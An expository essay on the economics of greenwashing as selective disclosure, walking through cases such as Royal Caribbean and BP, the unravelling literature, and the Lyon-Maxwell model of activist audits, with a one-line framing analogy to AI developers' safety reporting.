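# Selective disclosure under threat of activist audit: models of greenwashing and their bearing on AI developers' safety reporting

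## Greenwash and the theory of voluntary disclosure

Firms choose how much to publish about large parts of their environmental and social record. Economists use "greenwash" to mean publishing true, favourable facts about that record while withholding unfavourable ones that the firm knows. Activist groups sometimes investigate firms that do this and try to punish them with boycotts and bad publicity. A small branch of economics studies how firms change what they publish when they expect such an investigation. AI developers face the same kind of choice when they report the results of safety tests on their own models.

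The cruise line Royal Caribbean is a standard example. In 2003 the company cited its advanced wastewater treatment systems as a sign of environmental progress, but it had installed them on only three of its 26 ships. Those three sailed to Alaska, the only state that required the equipment, according to Breaking Travel News' *Oceana say Royal Caribbean must fix water treatment facilities*. The other ships legally discharged their wastewater into the sea without this treatment. The company's claim about the equipment was true, but a passenger who knew nothing else would have pictured a cleaner fleet than the one it ran.

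Oceana, an ocean conservation group, opened a campaign against Royal Caribbean that July. Its spokesman told the Bangor Daily News that the company had "touted themselves as an environmental leader". In *Victory!*, Oceana's chief executive, Sharpless (2004), describes eleven months of banners behind aeroplanes, leaflets on board ship in the middle of the night, and almost 90,000 pledges not to take a cruise. The company then committed to equipping every ship and publishing audits of how the systems performed, though it did not want to give Oceana the credit.

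### What counts as greenwash

In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) use the Royal Caribbean case, taken from an activist list of the worst offenders of 2003, to clarify a term that campaigners had used loosely. They define greenwash as selectively disclosing good news about a company's environmental or social performance, without fully disclosing the bad, to create "an overly positive corporate image". The *Concise Oxford* dictionary classes greenwash as disinformation. Lyon and Maxwell object that disinformation implies deliberately false messages, whereas activists mostly complain about true statements that mislead people who lack the background.

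Their clearest example comes from a voluntary register of greenhouse gas reductions that the US Department of Energy ran. The rules let electric utilities report on single projects, so they could legally describe the projects that had cut emissions and leave out their totals. Between 1995 and 2003 the participating utilities reported reductions while their total emissions rose.

Greenwash of this sort requires a mixed record, because the firm needs successes to publicize and failures to leave out. OnEarth's *Can the Cruise Industry Clean Up Its Act?* (2012) featured an example on its cover, a Royal Caribbean ship that had a state-of-the-art wastewater plant and 21,000 square feet of solar panels but burned up to 7,200 gallons of extremely dirty fuel an hour. A brochure that mentioned the panels and omitted the fuel would be greenwash, provided the company knew what its ship burned.

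Lyon and Maxwell cite TerraChoice's *The Six Sins of Greenwashing* (2007) to show how common the pattern is. TerraChoice, an environmental marketing firm, sent teams into six big-box stores, where they recorded 1,753 environmental claims on 1,018 products. It classed 57% of the claims under the "sin of the hidden trade-off". These claims presented a product as green based on one or a few attributes and left out others that might matter more. For example, one manufacturer promoted a printer's energy efficiency but ignored its hazardous materials. (Lyon and Maxwell give the figure as 57% of products, but it is a share of claims.) Less than 1% of the claims were plainly false.

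That ratio is a decent reason to model greenwash as selective truth, but it is weaker evidence of concealment, because TerraChoice judged claims by what they left out and did not establish what the sellers knew. For example, a paper maker that has never measured its water emissions commits the hidden trade-off without withholding any information.

People also use "greenwash" for several practices that the models in this literature leave out. Lying is the easiest to distinguish, since Royal Caribbean has done that too. In July 1999 it agreed to plead guilty to 21 felony counts and pay an $18 million criminal fine for dumping waste oil and hazardous chemicals and for making false statements, according to a release from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 1999). Prosecutors could charge the company over those statements, but they had no comparable grounds to charge it over a true claim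 about three ships.

Image advertising is harder to classify. When BP chose a green flower for its logo, it made no claim that anyone could check. Lyon and Maxwell exclude such advertising from their analysis, though they acknowledge that it also gives people an overly favourable impression.

Front groups deceive people about who is speaking. The list that named Royal Caribbean also named Salmon of the Americas, which Rampton, summarising the list, calls a front group for the aquaculture industry. Lyon and Maxwell treat front groups separately from greenwash, because a front group typically sends unverifiable messages to public officials, whereas greenwash consists of verifiable facts that a firm publishes to raise its own value.

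A broken promise is different again, because nobody can check a promise when a firm makes it. In *Royal Caribbean To Install Advanced Wastewater Purification Technology Fleet-Wide*, Oceana said it believed the company would finish upgrading its ships before 2008. OnEarth (2012) reported that the company, whose fleet had grown to 40 ships, was still budgeting $150 million to install advanced wastewater purification systems across it. The company may have broken its promise or only been slow to keep it, but in either case it need not have concealed anything when it made the commitment.

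Greenhushing is the opposite practice, in which a firm with a good record stays silent about it or understates it. In *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, Kim and Lyon (2014) returned to the Department of Energy's register and found that many utilities had overstated their reductions, while many others had understated theirs. They call understatement brownwash, and suggest that managers play down green spending when shareholders are likely to see it as waste.

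Lyon has since adopted a wider definition. *What is greenwashing?*, a web page on his research, quotes him as defining it as any communication that gives the listener an overly favourable impression of a company's greenness. That would include the logo, the front group and probably the promise, which the narrower definition excludes. Modellers still use the narrower definition because it gives them a definite set of facts to work with, each of which the firm may or may not know and may or may not publish.

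### Why a boast can draw more fire than silence

At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists held a mock Greenwash Academy Awards. BP won best greenwash for its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign, which featured the company's investments in renewable energy and left out its oil exploration. Exxon had for years been among the loudest climate change sceptics, yet according to Lyon and Maxwell it attracted less attention from activists than BP. They offer the contrast as an illustration and do not count campaigns against either company. BP's rebranding was also partly the kind of image advertising that their definition of greenwash excludes.

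Still, there are reasons to expect activists to behave this way. Lyon and Maxwell point to harm that spreads beyond the people who believe the claim. According to TerraChoice, misleading claims take market share from products with real environmental benefits and lead shoppers to distrust even honest green claims. A company that makes no claims causes neither harm, however much it pollutes.

A company that boasts also gives activists an image to attack. Oceana's campaign director complained that Royal Caribbean disregarded the waters and sea life it highlighted in its advertising. A company that sells holidays on that image has more to lose from such a complaint than one that never used it. The activists' motives are hard to disentangle in a case like this. Oceana demanded treatment plants on every ship, and corrected advertisements would not have satisfied it.

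Lyon and Maxwell cite interviews from 2005 in which many managers responsible for social programmes worried that promoting the programmes would look self-serving, and many reported little or no self-promotion. If a firm with a good record keeps quiet for that reason, the public loses true information. The size of that loss depends on what people conclude from silence, a problem economists had been working on since the early 1980s.

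### Verifiable information, beliefs and equilibrium

These models assume verifiable information. A firm can withhold a fact, but outsiders can check whatever it does state, so it never lies. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with a diamond seller. Anyone can weigh a diamond, so the seller can guarantee its weight in writing, but no third party can check a claim that it will make the buyer happy. Grossman counts the seller of a one-ounce diamond as truthful even if the seller says only that it weighs at least half an ounce, or says nothing. The number of ships with a treatment plant can be checked, like the diamond's weight.

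If firms cannot lie, the audience's only problem is interpreting what they leave out. The models assume it does this using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. In simple cases, the audience lists the situations that would have produced what it observed, weights each by how likely it was to begin with, and calculates each one's share of the total weight.

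The audience's reading of silence depends on which firms stay silent, and a firm's decision to stay silent depends on how the audience will read it. An equilibrium is a state in which the two fit together. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, works this out for a salesman who holds several facts about his product and a buyer who decides how much to buy. His equilibrium has three components:

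- a reporting strategy, which fixes what the salesman reports for every set of facts he might hold, and which must serve him best given how the buyer reacts;
- a purchasing strategy, which fixes how much the buyer takes after each report, and which must serve the buyer best given what he believes;
- a conjecture, meaning what the buyer concludes from each report, which must match the way the salesman actually behaves.

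Milgrom adds that the buyer must respond sensibly to every report, including those the salesman never makes in equilibrium. Without that requirement, the game has a silly solution in which the buyer decides in advance to ignore whatever he hears and the salesman, knowing this, tells him nothing useful.

### Unravelling

Suppose three firms have environmental records that investors would value at 100, 30 and 20 if they could see them. Investors know the three values but not which firm has which, and publishing a record costs nothing. If all three firms stay silent, investors value each at the average, 50. The best firm therefore publishes, which raises its value to 100. Investors then value the two silent firms at their average, 25, so the firm worth 30 publishes too. Investors now know that the remaining firm is worth 20, whether or not it publishes.

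Economists call this process unravelling. In Grossman's example, a monopolist sells boxes that can hold from zero to 100 apples. If the seller promises on the label that a box holds at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the box has no label, the buyer should conclude that it is empty. Grossman thought this result obvious for a market that new sellers can freely enter, where good sellers will always want to distinguish themselves from bad ones. He found it remarkable that it also holds for a monopolist.

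Milgrom proves the general case as follows. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will report something else only if it leaves the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the truth. But a buyer who uses Bayes' rule is right on average. If his estimates never fall below the truth and equal it on average, they cannot exceed it in any case, so the salesman gains nothing by concealment. Milgrom and Roberts, in a 1986 paper that Lyon and Maxwell build on, emphasize the audience's attitude. With a single informed firm, an audience that assumes the worst whenever information is missing can induce full disclosure.

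If this argument held in practice, firms would gain nothing from greenwash and nobody would need to campaign against it. Travellers would have inferred from Royal Caribbean's silence about the other 23 ships that those ships had no advanced systems. Grossman asked whether laws that compel disclosure achieve anything that a law against lying does not, and under his assumptions they add little.

Milgrom himself found one limit to the argument. If the buyer can absorb only a few of the salesman's facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones, as many as the buyer can absorb, and the buyer assumes that every other fact is no better than the worst he has heard. The buyer knows that the salesman is selecting, but is still less well informed than he would be if he knew all the facts. Anyone judging a company from a short summary is in roughly this position.

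### Two reasons that unravelling fails

Publishing may require a firm to pay auditors and lawyers, or may give useful information to competitors. Robert Verrecchia included such costs in a 1983 model. If publishing costs 20 in the three-firm example, the best firm still publishes, since it keeps 80. The firm worth 30 would keep only 10, which is less than investors would give it even if they took it for the worst firm. It therefore stays silent, and investors value the two silent firms at 25 each, which is five too much for the weakest firm and five too little for the other.

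The size of the cost determines how far the unravelling goes. At a cost of 4, the middle firm would publish after all, because 26 is more than 25. At a cost of 90, even the best firm would keep quiet. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises Verrecchia's result that a higher fixed cost raises the threshold, so news has to be better before a firm will publish it. Verrecchia later showed that more precise information lowers the threshold, because withholding it does the firm more damage.

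The cost of disclosure explains some silence, but it doesn't explain greenwash well. A utility that has already written a report on its successful project could add its total emissions at almost no cost. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines this harder case, where managers withhold information, such as an earnings forecast, whose release would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. Dye argues that they can do so because investors cannot be sure the manager has the information. Milgrom had already noted that the buyer in his model could in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he suggested dropping that assumption but did not pursue the idea.

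Dropping it changes the example. Suppose there are now six firms, two worth 100, two worth 30 and two worth 20, and publishing is free again. In each pair, one firm has measured its record and the other has not, so the second has nothing to publish. Investors cannot tell which firms have measured. The informed firm worth 100 publishes. Five silent firms remain, three that do not know their own worth and two that do. Their average value is 40, so the informed firm worth 30 does better by keeping quiet, and the unravelling stops after one step.

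Investors in this example correctly value silence at 40 rather than 50, because they know that two of the five silent firms are hiding something. Any lower value would be unfair to the three firms that have nothing to disclose. Those three are worth 50 on average, so the other two firms' concealment lowers their valuation by 10. This is one reason activists might object to selective disclosure even when the public is suitably sceptical, since the scepticism also falls on innocent firms.

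Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, describe a situation in which a firm reveals that it has been withholding information. Suppose investors learn from another source that a silent firm cannot be worth 100, so they now value it at 25. If the firm knows it is worth 30, it has reason to disclose this, but doing so shows that it had the figure all along.

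A firm in these models has a single piece of news, which it either publishes or keeps. Greenwash requires at least two, one to advertise and one to hide. Hyun Song Shin's 2003 model provides them, and Lyon and Maxwell start from it. Suppose a firm runs two activities, each of which turns out well half the time, and suppose that when the firm reports it has learned the outcome of any given activity half the time. The firm publishes one success and says nothing about the other activity. That other activity began with four equally likely possibilities:

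| How the second activity turned out | Does the firm know? | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Yes | Publishes it |
| Success | No | Has nothing to publish |
| Failure | No | Has nothing to publish |
| Failure | Yes | Withholds it |

If the firm is silent about the second activity, the audience can rule out the first row, and it should lower the chance that the activity succeeded from one in two to one in three. A firm in the last row benefits from staying silent, because publishing would have cut that chance to zero. In Shin's model, it is an equilibrium for firms to publish successes and withhold failures. The audience discounts what it reads by the right amount, but a firm with a mixed record still looks better than it is.

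The only sanction in any of these models is a lower valuation, which the audience applies to every firm that leaves the same gap in its report. Nobody investigates whether a particular firm knew of its failure or punishes it for disclosing only part of what it knew. A 2003 model by Sinclair-Desgagné and Gozlan does include an activist, but one who punishes firms whose environmental performance he expects to be poor. Under that rule, Exxon should have fared worse in Johannesburg. Lyon and Maxwell argued that the literature lacked an audience that punishes partial disclosure itself, and they supplied one by adding to Shin's model an activist who audits firms that report only good news.

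## The Lyon-Maxwell model of an audit threat

Lyon and Maxwell base the structure of their game on Shin's *Disclosures and Asset Returns* (2003), but simplify how the firm's activities combine into a share price. In their model, the threat of an audit always reduces greenwash. Some firms respond by publishing their failures alongside their successes, while others stop publishing their successes. A firm's response depends on how well people expected it to perform and how much it knows about its own record.

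### The firm, its investors and the activist

A firm runs two activities that affect the environment, such as wastewater treatment and fuel for a cruise line. Each activity succeeds with probability r, adding u to the firm's value, or fails with probability 1−r, adding a smaller amount d. Investors know r from the start. The model leaves out the rest of the business because investors have already priced it, so before any news arrives the firm is worth 2(ru + (1−r)d).

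The manager then learns the outcome of each activity with probability θ. He publishes as much of what he has learned as he likes, and investors set a new share price. Later, everyone learns both outcomes, and the price moves to the firm's true value whatever he reported. Greenwash can therefore inflate the price only temporarily. The manager still wants this because he cares about the interim price, which his bonus, for example, may depend on.

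When the manager writes his report, he is in one of six positions. The table shows how likely each is and what the firm would be worth if investors knew exactly what he knows. The letter m stands for ru + (1−r)d, the average worth of an activity that nobody has news about.

| What the manager knows | Probability | Value if investors knew it too | Probability when r = θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes | r²θ² | 2u | 1/16 |
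| One success, other outcome unknown | 2rθ(1−θ) | u + m | 1/4 |
| One success and one failure | 2r(1−r)θ² | u + d | 1/8 |
| Neither outcome | (1−θ)² | 2m | 1/4 |
| One failure, other outcome unknown | 2(1−r)θ(1−θ) | d + m | 1/4 |
| Two failures | (1−r)²θ² | 2d | 1/16 |

Whenever a firm publishes a success and says nothing about its other activity, the activist investigates whether the firm is hiding a failure. If it is, then with probability α the activist gets hard evidence and runs a campaign, perhaps a boycott, that costs the firm P. Otherwise nothing happens. So α covers every step from starting an audit to successfully punishing the firm.

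The manager weighs the average cost of being caught, αP, against what he could gain. His gain is at most u − d, which he would get if investors were certain that the undisclosed activity had succeeded. Lyon and Maxwell combine the two into a single measure of pressure, η = αP/(u−d). The model treats a campaign that costs the firm twice u − d and succeeds one time in eight as the same threat as one that costs half of u − d and succeeds half the time, because both give η = 0.25.

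Final outcomes don't show which failures the manager already knew about when he wrote his report, so an activist who waited until all the outcomes were public and then punished the firm would be punishing bad performance rather than greenwash. In July 2010, three months after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill began, Maxwell (2010), in *Beyond Petroleum Case Makes Pitfalls of Greenwashing Crystal Clear*, called BP a classic case of what can happen to firms that put greenwash ahead of transparent disclosure. In the model, however, a spill is a bad outcome coming to light, and it would have cut BP's value even if the company had never advertised its renewable energy.

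### Why only the mixed record matters

In five of the six positions, the manager's choice is easy and the activist does not affect it. If he knows only good news, he publishes all of it. A firm that reports one success because it has no news about the other activity will attract an investigation, but it has hidden nothing for the activist to find. If the manager knows nothing, he has nothing to publish. If he knows only of failures, he withholds them, and the activist does not investigate because he has not claimed any success.

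The remaining case is a manager who knows of one success and one failure. He could publish both, publish neither, or publish only the success, which is greenwash. He could also publish only the failure, but Lyon and Maxwell follow Shin in assuming that when a firm admits a failure, investors assume any activity it hasn't reported also failed, so he gains nothing by leaving out the success.

In the model, at most one firm in eight has a mixed record if the manager learns each outcome half the time, and only 8% do when r is 0.8. The threat of an audit therefore leaves most firms' reports unchanged. Even a firm that would publish a mixed record in full hides its failures when it has no success to report.

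### What each report is worth

The arithmetic is simplest with u = 1 and d = 0, so that the firm's value is the number of successes investors expect it to have. (For other values, multiply the payoffs below by u − d and add 2d.)

Suppose investors expect firms to publish their successes and withhold their failures. An activity missing from the report is then either a success the manager had not heard about, which has probability r(1−θ), or a failure, which has probability 1−r. The chance that it succeeded is therefore

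q = r(1−θ) / (1−rθ).

Lyon and Maxwell write their payoffs out in full, and the letter q is a shorthand for a fraction that keeps coming up in them. With r and θ both at 0.5 it is one in three, the same discount that investors apply when there is no activist. For a manager with a mixed record, the three reports are then worth:

- full disclosure: 1, because investors see one success and one failure;
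- greenwash: 1 + q − η, because investors see one success, give the other activity a chance q of being another, and the activist imposes an expected cost of η;
- silence: 2q, because investors give each activity a chance q.

Compared with full disclosure, greenwash gains the firm q, because a failure that would have counted for zero now counts for q. Compared with silence, it gains 1−q, because a success that investors would have valued at q now counts for one. Greenwash is the manager's best choice only if each gain is at least as large as the expected penalty, η, so q must lie between η and 1−η. Hiding a failure gains too little to justify the risk if investors expect very little of the firm, and so does announcing a success if they expect a great deal. Solving the two conditions for r shows that firms greenwash for certain when r lies between η/(θη+1−θ) and (1−η)/(1−θη).

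The payoffs change if investors expect full disclosure from any firm with a mixed record. They will then believe that a firm reporting a single success has no news about its other activity, and will give that activity its original chance of success, r, which is higher than q. Greenwash is now worth 1 + r − η, while silence is still worth 2q. The manager will disclose fully, as investors expect, only if r is no greater than η and 2q is no greater than 1, the value of full disclosure. Preventing greenwash takes a larger penalty when investors are trusting than when they are sceptical, because trusting investors are easier to mislead.

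If investors instead expect a firm with a mixed record to say nothing, a lone success is again worth 1 + r − η to a firm that is hiding a failure. Silence is no longer worth exactly 2q, because the silent firms now include some with mixed records, each worth 1. The manager stays silent if the average over all silent firms is at least 1 + r − η. Working out that average gives the boundary at which he is indifferent between silence and greenwash:

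(1−r)(1+r²θ²) / (1−θr(2−(2−r)θ)) = η.

This equation has no tidy solution for r, but it is easy to solve numerically.

### Proposition 1

These comparisons produce the paper's main result, that firms with mixed records fall into five groups according to r when η is between zero and one half. The last column gives the boundaries for η = 0.25 and θ = 0.5.

| Range of r | What a firm with a mixed record does | Example |
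|---|---|---|
| Below η | Full disclosure | Below 0.25 |
| From η to η/(θη+1−θ) | Randomises between full disclosure and greenwash | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| From η/(θη+1−θ) to (1−η)/(1−θη) | Greenwash | 0.40 to 0.857 |
| From (1−η)/(1−θη) to the solution of the equation above | Randomises between greenwash and silence | 0.857 to about 0.936 |
| Above that solution | Silence | Above about 0.936 |

When there is no penalty, every firm with a mixed record greenwashes, as in Shin's model. Any penalty, however small, stops the firms that investors consider most likely or least likely to succeed. At η = 0.25, most firms still greenwash, but a firm that investors expect to succeed 95% of the time says nothing about a mixed record.

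Some firms randomise because investors would be wrong to expect either greenwash or full disclosure with certainty. Suppose a firm has r = 0.5, θ = 0.5 and η = 0.4. If investors expect it to disclose a mixed record in full, greenwash is worth 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, more than the 1 it gets from full disclosure, so it will greenwash. If they expect greenwash, greenwash is worth only 1.33 − 0.4 = 0.93, so it will disclose in full. Investors' beliefs match what the firm does only if they expect it to greenwash half the time. Four out of five firms that report a single success are then honest, so the report is worth 1.4 − 0.4 = 1, the same as full disclosure. This leaves the manager indifferent between the two, and so willing to greenwash half the time.

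A firm in this band greenwashes with probability (r/η − 1)(1−θ)/((1−r)θ). This probability can represent the share of otherwise identical firms that greenwash, so managers need not choose at random. The same interpretation applies further up the range, where firms randomise between greenwash and silence. If r is 0.8 and η is 0.4, a firm with a mixed record greenwashes about 64% of the time and otherwise says nothing. No firm randomises between full disclosure and silence.

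As η rises to one half, the range in which firms greenwash for certain shrinks to a single point, r = 1/(2−θ), though firms near that point still greenwash some of the time. Once η reaches 1, the penalty cancels out any gain from greenwash, so firms with r below 1/(2−θ) disclose a mixed record in full and firms with r above it say nothing. Greenwash can disappear at a lower η. When θ is 0.5, it is already gone at η = 2/3.

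### What happens when the penalty rises

The table shows how the pressure affects two firms at a low and a high penalty. Both firms learn each outcome half the time, but the weaker one has r = 0.5 and the stronger one has r = 0.8. The table gives the value of each report to a manager with a mixed record, based on what investors expect in equilibrium. The last column gives the average number of outcomes the firm will publish across all six positions.

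| Firm | η | Full disclosure | Greenwash | Silence | Choice | Expected disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker (r = 0.5) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.67 | Greenwash | 0.50 |
| Weaker (r = 0.5) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | Full disclosure | 0.625 |
| Stronger (r = 0.8) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 1.33 | Greenwash | 0.80 |
| Stronger (r = 0.8) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.27 | Silence | 0.72 |

Both firms greenwash at the low penalty, but neither does at the high one. At the high penalty, a weaker firm with a mixed record publishes both its success and its failure, while a stronger firm with a mixed record publishes nothing. Expected disclosures change only slightly because the firms behave differently only when their records are mixed. The weaker firm has a mixed record 12.5% of the time and then publishes two facts instead of one, which raises its expected disclosures by 0.125. The stronger firm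 has a mixed record 8% of the time and then publishes no facts instead of one, which lowers its expected disclosures by 0.08.

The two firms behave differently because investors assume different things about them when they stay silent. Investors give each of the weaker firm's activities a one in three chance of having succeeded. Announcing a success therefore adds two thirds to its value and admitting a failure takes away one third, so disclosing one of each raises its value overall. For the stronger firm the chance is two in three, so a success adds only one third, a failure takes away two thirds, and disclosing both lowers its value. It would announce its success only if it could leave out its failure, and when the activist makes that too expensive, it prefers to say nothing.

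The dividing line is at q = 1/2, or equivalently r = 1/(2−θ). Lyon and Maxwell call firms above it "uninformed greens" and those below it "informed browns". The names are a little misleading, because when θ is 0.5 the line is at r = 0.667, so a firm that succeeds 60% of the time counts as brown. The line also moves up as a firm learns more about its own record, so two firms with the same r can fall on different sides of it.

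Proposition 2 generalises the example. A higher expected penalty reduces greenwash. It also makes uninformed greens more likely to stay silent and informed browns more likely to disclose fully, or leaves these probabilities unchanged. To prove this, Lyon and Maxwell argue that the regions in which firms greenwash or randomise shrink as η rises. One step is wrong, because the band of firms that randomise between full disclosure and greenwash at first widens as η rises from zero.

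The result also holds for each firm separately. An informed brown greenwashes until η reaches q, then does so less and less often, and discloses in full once η reaches r. For the weaker firm, this change happens gradually between η = 0.33 and η = 0.5. An uninformed green greenwashes until η reaches 1−q and then moves gradually to silence. The stronger firm also begins to change at 0.33 and is silent by about 0.53. A higher penalty never leads either firm to greenwash more.

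Lyon and Maxwell advise activists who want more disclosure to choose their targets carefully, because firms with poor prospects are more likely to respond to pressure by disclosing more, whereas firms with good prospects and incomplete knowledge of their own record may "clam up". According to the paper, activists mostly target companies that do a lot of damage and know it, so they may already be choosing well. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026) finds a similar pattern using a different model, in which publicity itself attracts scrutiny and the firms with the best prior reputations publicise less than those with middling reputations.

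### Why better firms need not disclose more

In a model without an activist, greener firms publish more because they have more good news. If every firm with a mixed record greenwashes, the expected number of disclosures equals the expected number of successes the manager knows about, 2rθ, which rises with r.

An audit threat adds an opposing effect. According to Corollary 3, if two firms have mixed records and the same θ, the one with the lower r publishes at least as much, on average, as the other. Firms with the lowest r publish both outcomes, those with intermediate r publish one, and those with the highest r publish none.

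Proposition 4 combines the two effects. If two firms would treat a mixed record in the same way, the one with the higher r has more expected disclosures. If they would treat it differently, it may have more or fewer. The formulas for the two extremes are:

- full disclosure of mixed records: 2rθ(1+θ−rθ);
- silence about mixed records: 2r²θ² + 2rθ(1−θ).

Expected disclosures rise with r under both strategies, but drop at the boundary where firms switch from one to the other. With η = 1 and θ = 0.5, the boundary is at r = 0.667, where expected disclosures fall from 0.78 to 0.56. A firm with r = 0.6 has 0.72 expected disclosures, while a better firm with r = 0.7 has only 0.595. A silent firm needs an r of about 0.84 to publish as much as a firm just below the boundary.

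Lyon and Maxwell argue in their proof that expected disclosures can fall as r rises among firms that randomise between full disclosure and greenwash, if θ is small. But their derivation omits a term. With the term restored, expected disclosures rise with r throughout that band and fall only where firms turn to silence. The proposition still holds, but its cause is narrower than the proof suggests, because better firms publish less than worse ones only if the threat is strong enough to silence them.

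All of these comparisons rank firms by r, their chance of success before anyone knows the results. Lyon and Maxwell considered ranking them by what the manager knows when he reports, but found no obvious order. It isn't clear, for example, whether a firm with one success and one failure is doing better or worse than a firm with no results yet, because that depends on the second firm's r.

The proposition bears on a disagreement among earlier empirical studies about whether cleaner firms disclose more. If the model is right, neither answer holds in general, and a researcher who compares performance with disclosure but ignores activist pressure could find either. Lyon and Maxwell recommend measuring both performance and activist pressure, and allowing the effect of one on disclosure to depend on the other. They contrast their result with the 2003 model by Sinclair-Desgagné and Gozlan, in which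 a firm always discloses more when people think it more likely to cause damage. They attribute the difference to that model's assumption that the firm knows its record for certain.

### The premises of the model

The results depend on several assumptions, some of which Lyon and Maxwell defend and some of which they adopt for convenience.

- **Facts are verifiable.** This rules out vague wording as well as lies. Investors can also tell exactly which activities a report leaves out, because they know that there are two.
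- **Everyone knows r, and it is accurate.** Whether a firm opens up or goes quiet depends on what investors expected before they read anything. The model does not cover a new company about which people disagree, or one whose good reputation is undeserved.
- **The activist follows a fixed rule and never accuses wrongly.** It investigates every report of a lone success, has no budget to run out of, and does no harm to a firm that turns out to be hiding nothing. Lyon and Maxwell chose a rule because economists have no agreed account of what activists want, comparable to the assumption that firms maximise profits.
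- **Nobody punishes silence.** A silent firm loses some of its share price if investors grow suspicious, but it faces no campaign. The uninformed greens depend on this refuge. The abstract of the 2006 working paper by Lyon and Maxwell suggests that mandatory disclosure could do better than activists, but that the penalties it needs might be too large to be politically acceptable.
- **Performance is fixed.** The firm can't raise r by spending money on cleaner technology, and it can't choose its activities with the report in mind. The two activities are also equally important. Lyon and Maxwell mention the accusation that some firms pick projects that are easy to complete and do little good, and they leave it for future work.

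Because performance is fixed in the model, what a firm publishes does not affect the environment. The model also omits the harm to shoppers and honest competitors that may provoke activists. Investors are right on average, so overvalued firms gain only at the expense of undervalued ones. We therefore cannot use the model to judge whether an activist campaign leaves society better off, or how large the penalty should be. Lyon and Maxwell's survey of the wider field, *Corporate Social Responsibility and the Environment* (2007), calls the welfare effects of corporate greening "subtle and situation-contingent".

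Counting disclosures doesn't settle the matter either, because investors can value a firm more accurately when it discloses less. Lyon and Maxwell say that the public receives less information when a firm moves from greenwash to silence, and by their count it does. But when the stronger firm has a mixed record and is worth 1, investors value it at 1.67 if it greenwashes and at 1.27 if it stays silent under the high penalty.

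The change also affects the share prices of other firms with the same prospects. The price of an honest firm that reports its only known success rises from 1.67 to 1.80, the value its evidence supports. The price of silent firms falls from 1.33 to 1.27, including those that have no results to report and are worth 1.60 on average. Averaged over all six positions, the squared gap between the share price and the value justified by the manager's information falls by about a third, from 0.107 to 0.071. Investors in this example price the firm more accurately even though they see fewer facts. Someone who wanted the facts themselves, such as a customer who cares about wastewater but not fuel, would still be worse off.

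## How much a firm knows about its own record

A firm can hide a failure only because investors think the firm may not know the outcome. In the Lyon-Maxwell model, θ is the share of outcomes that managers learn, so a higher θ makes ignorance a less plausible excuse. In the earlier example, where half of all activities succeed and managers learn half of the outcomes, an activity missing from a report had a one in three chance of having succeeded. If managers learn 80% of outcomes, the chance falls to one in six, and at 95% it is about one in twenty.

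### Better knowledge and less greenwash

The effect is easiest to see among firms that randomise between full disclosure and greenwashing. Such a firm greenwashes a mixed record with probability (r/η − 1)(1−θ)/((1−r)θ), which falls as θ rises. The table applies this formula to a firm with r = 0.5 that faces a penalty of η = 0.4. In the first row, θ is too low for the formula to apply, and the firm greenwashes whenever it can.

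| θ | Chance of greenwash, given a mixed record | Chance of greenwash overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 6.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 4.0% |
| 0.95 | about 0.03 | 1.2% |

A firm can hide a failure only if some other firms report a lone success honestly, because they don't know the rest of their own record. In each of the last three rows, one in five reports of a lone success conceals a failure, which is the proportion that leaves the manager indifferent. Because that proportion stays fixed, concealment must become rarer as fewer firms are ignorant of their records.

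The last column shows that better measurement doesn't reduce greenwash at first. A firm can't withhold a failure it doesn't know about, so one that has measured very little may greenwash more often once it begins to measure.

By Proposition 5, firms with mixed records move to full disclosure as θ approaches 1, whatever their r, which restores the unravelling result. This requires some penalty, however small. Without one, firms with mixed records greenwash at every θ below 1, even though investors discount their reports almost completely. A weak threat works only if firms know their own records very well. At η = 0.05, a firm with r = 0.5 greenwashes with certainty until θ reaches about 0.95.

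Better knowledge also raises the threshold between openness and silence, 1/(2−θ), to 0.833 when θ is 0.8. The stronger firm from the last section, with r = 0.8, now falls below it. Under a penalty of η = 1, this firm used to say nothing about a mixed record. Silence is now worth 0.89 to it, less than the 1 it gets from full disclosure, so it publishes both outcomes. Its expected disclosures rise from 0.72 to 1.48. A little over half of the increase comes from this change of strategy, and the rest comes from knowing about more successes.

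At a middling penalty, the same improvement can lead to greenwashing. If η is 0.6, the stronger firm stays silent about a mixed record at θ = 0.5, but at θ = 0.8 it greenwashes about 42% of the time and otherwise discloses in full. At the higher θ, investors' suspicion makes silence unattractive, and the penalty is too small to rule out greenwashing.

### Environmental management systems

Lyon and Maxwell interpret a rise in θ as a firm adopting an environmental management system, a set of procedures for bringing environmental matters into everyday decisions. ISO 14001, an international standard, is the best-known example. Any such system must include a reliable way to measure the firm's impacts.

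Governments already offered firms financial and regulatory incentives to adopt environmental management systems, hoping to improve environmental performance. Lyon and Maxwell quote Coglianese and Nash, who thought this hope rested on "untested optimism". Lyon and Maxwell's own case for public support assumes only that the system helps the manager learn more about the firm's record and that investors know this, not that performance improves. Investors then become more suspicious of silence, and an activist who threatens to punish greenwash is more likely to get full disclosure than to make the firm say nothing. Activists' audits and management systems therefore work better together.

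In this model, firms have no reason of their own to adopt a system, because θ does not affect their value before any news arrives. Once a manager knows of a failure, he would rather not have the system, because it makes feigned ignorance harder to believe. Lyon and Maxwell add that a manager with no failures is indifferent to the system, but that is true in general only if he knows of two successes. A manager who knows of one success and has no news of the other activity is also worse off with the system, because it makes his real ignorance harder to believe.

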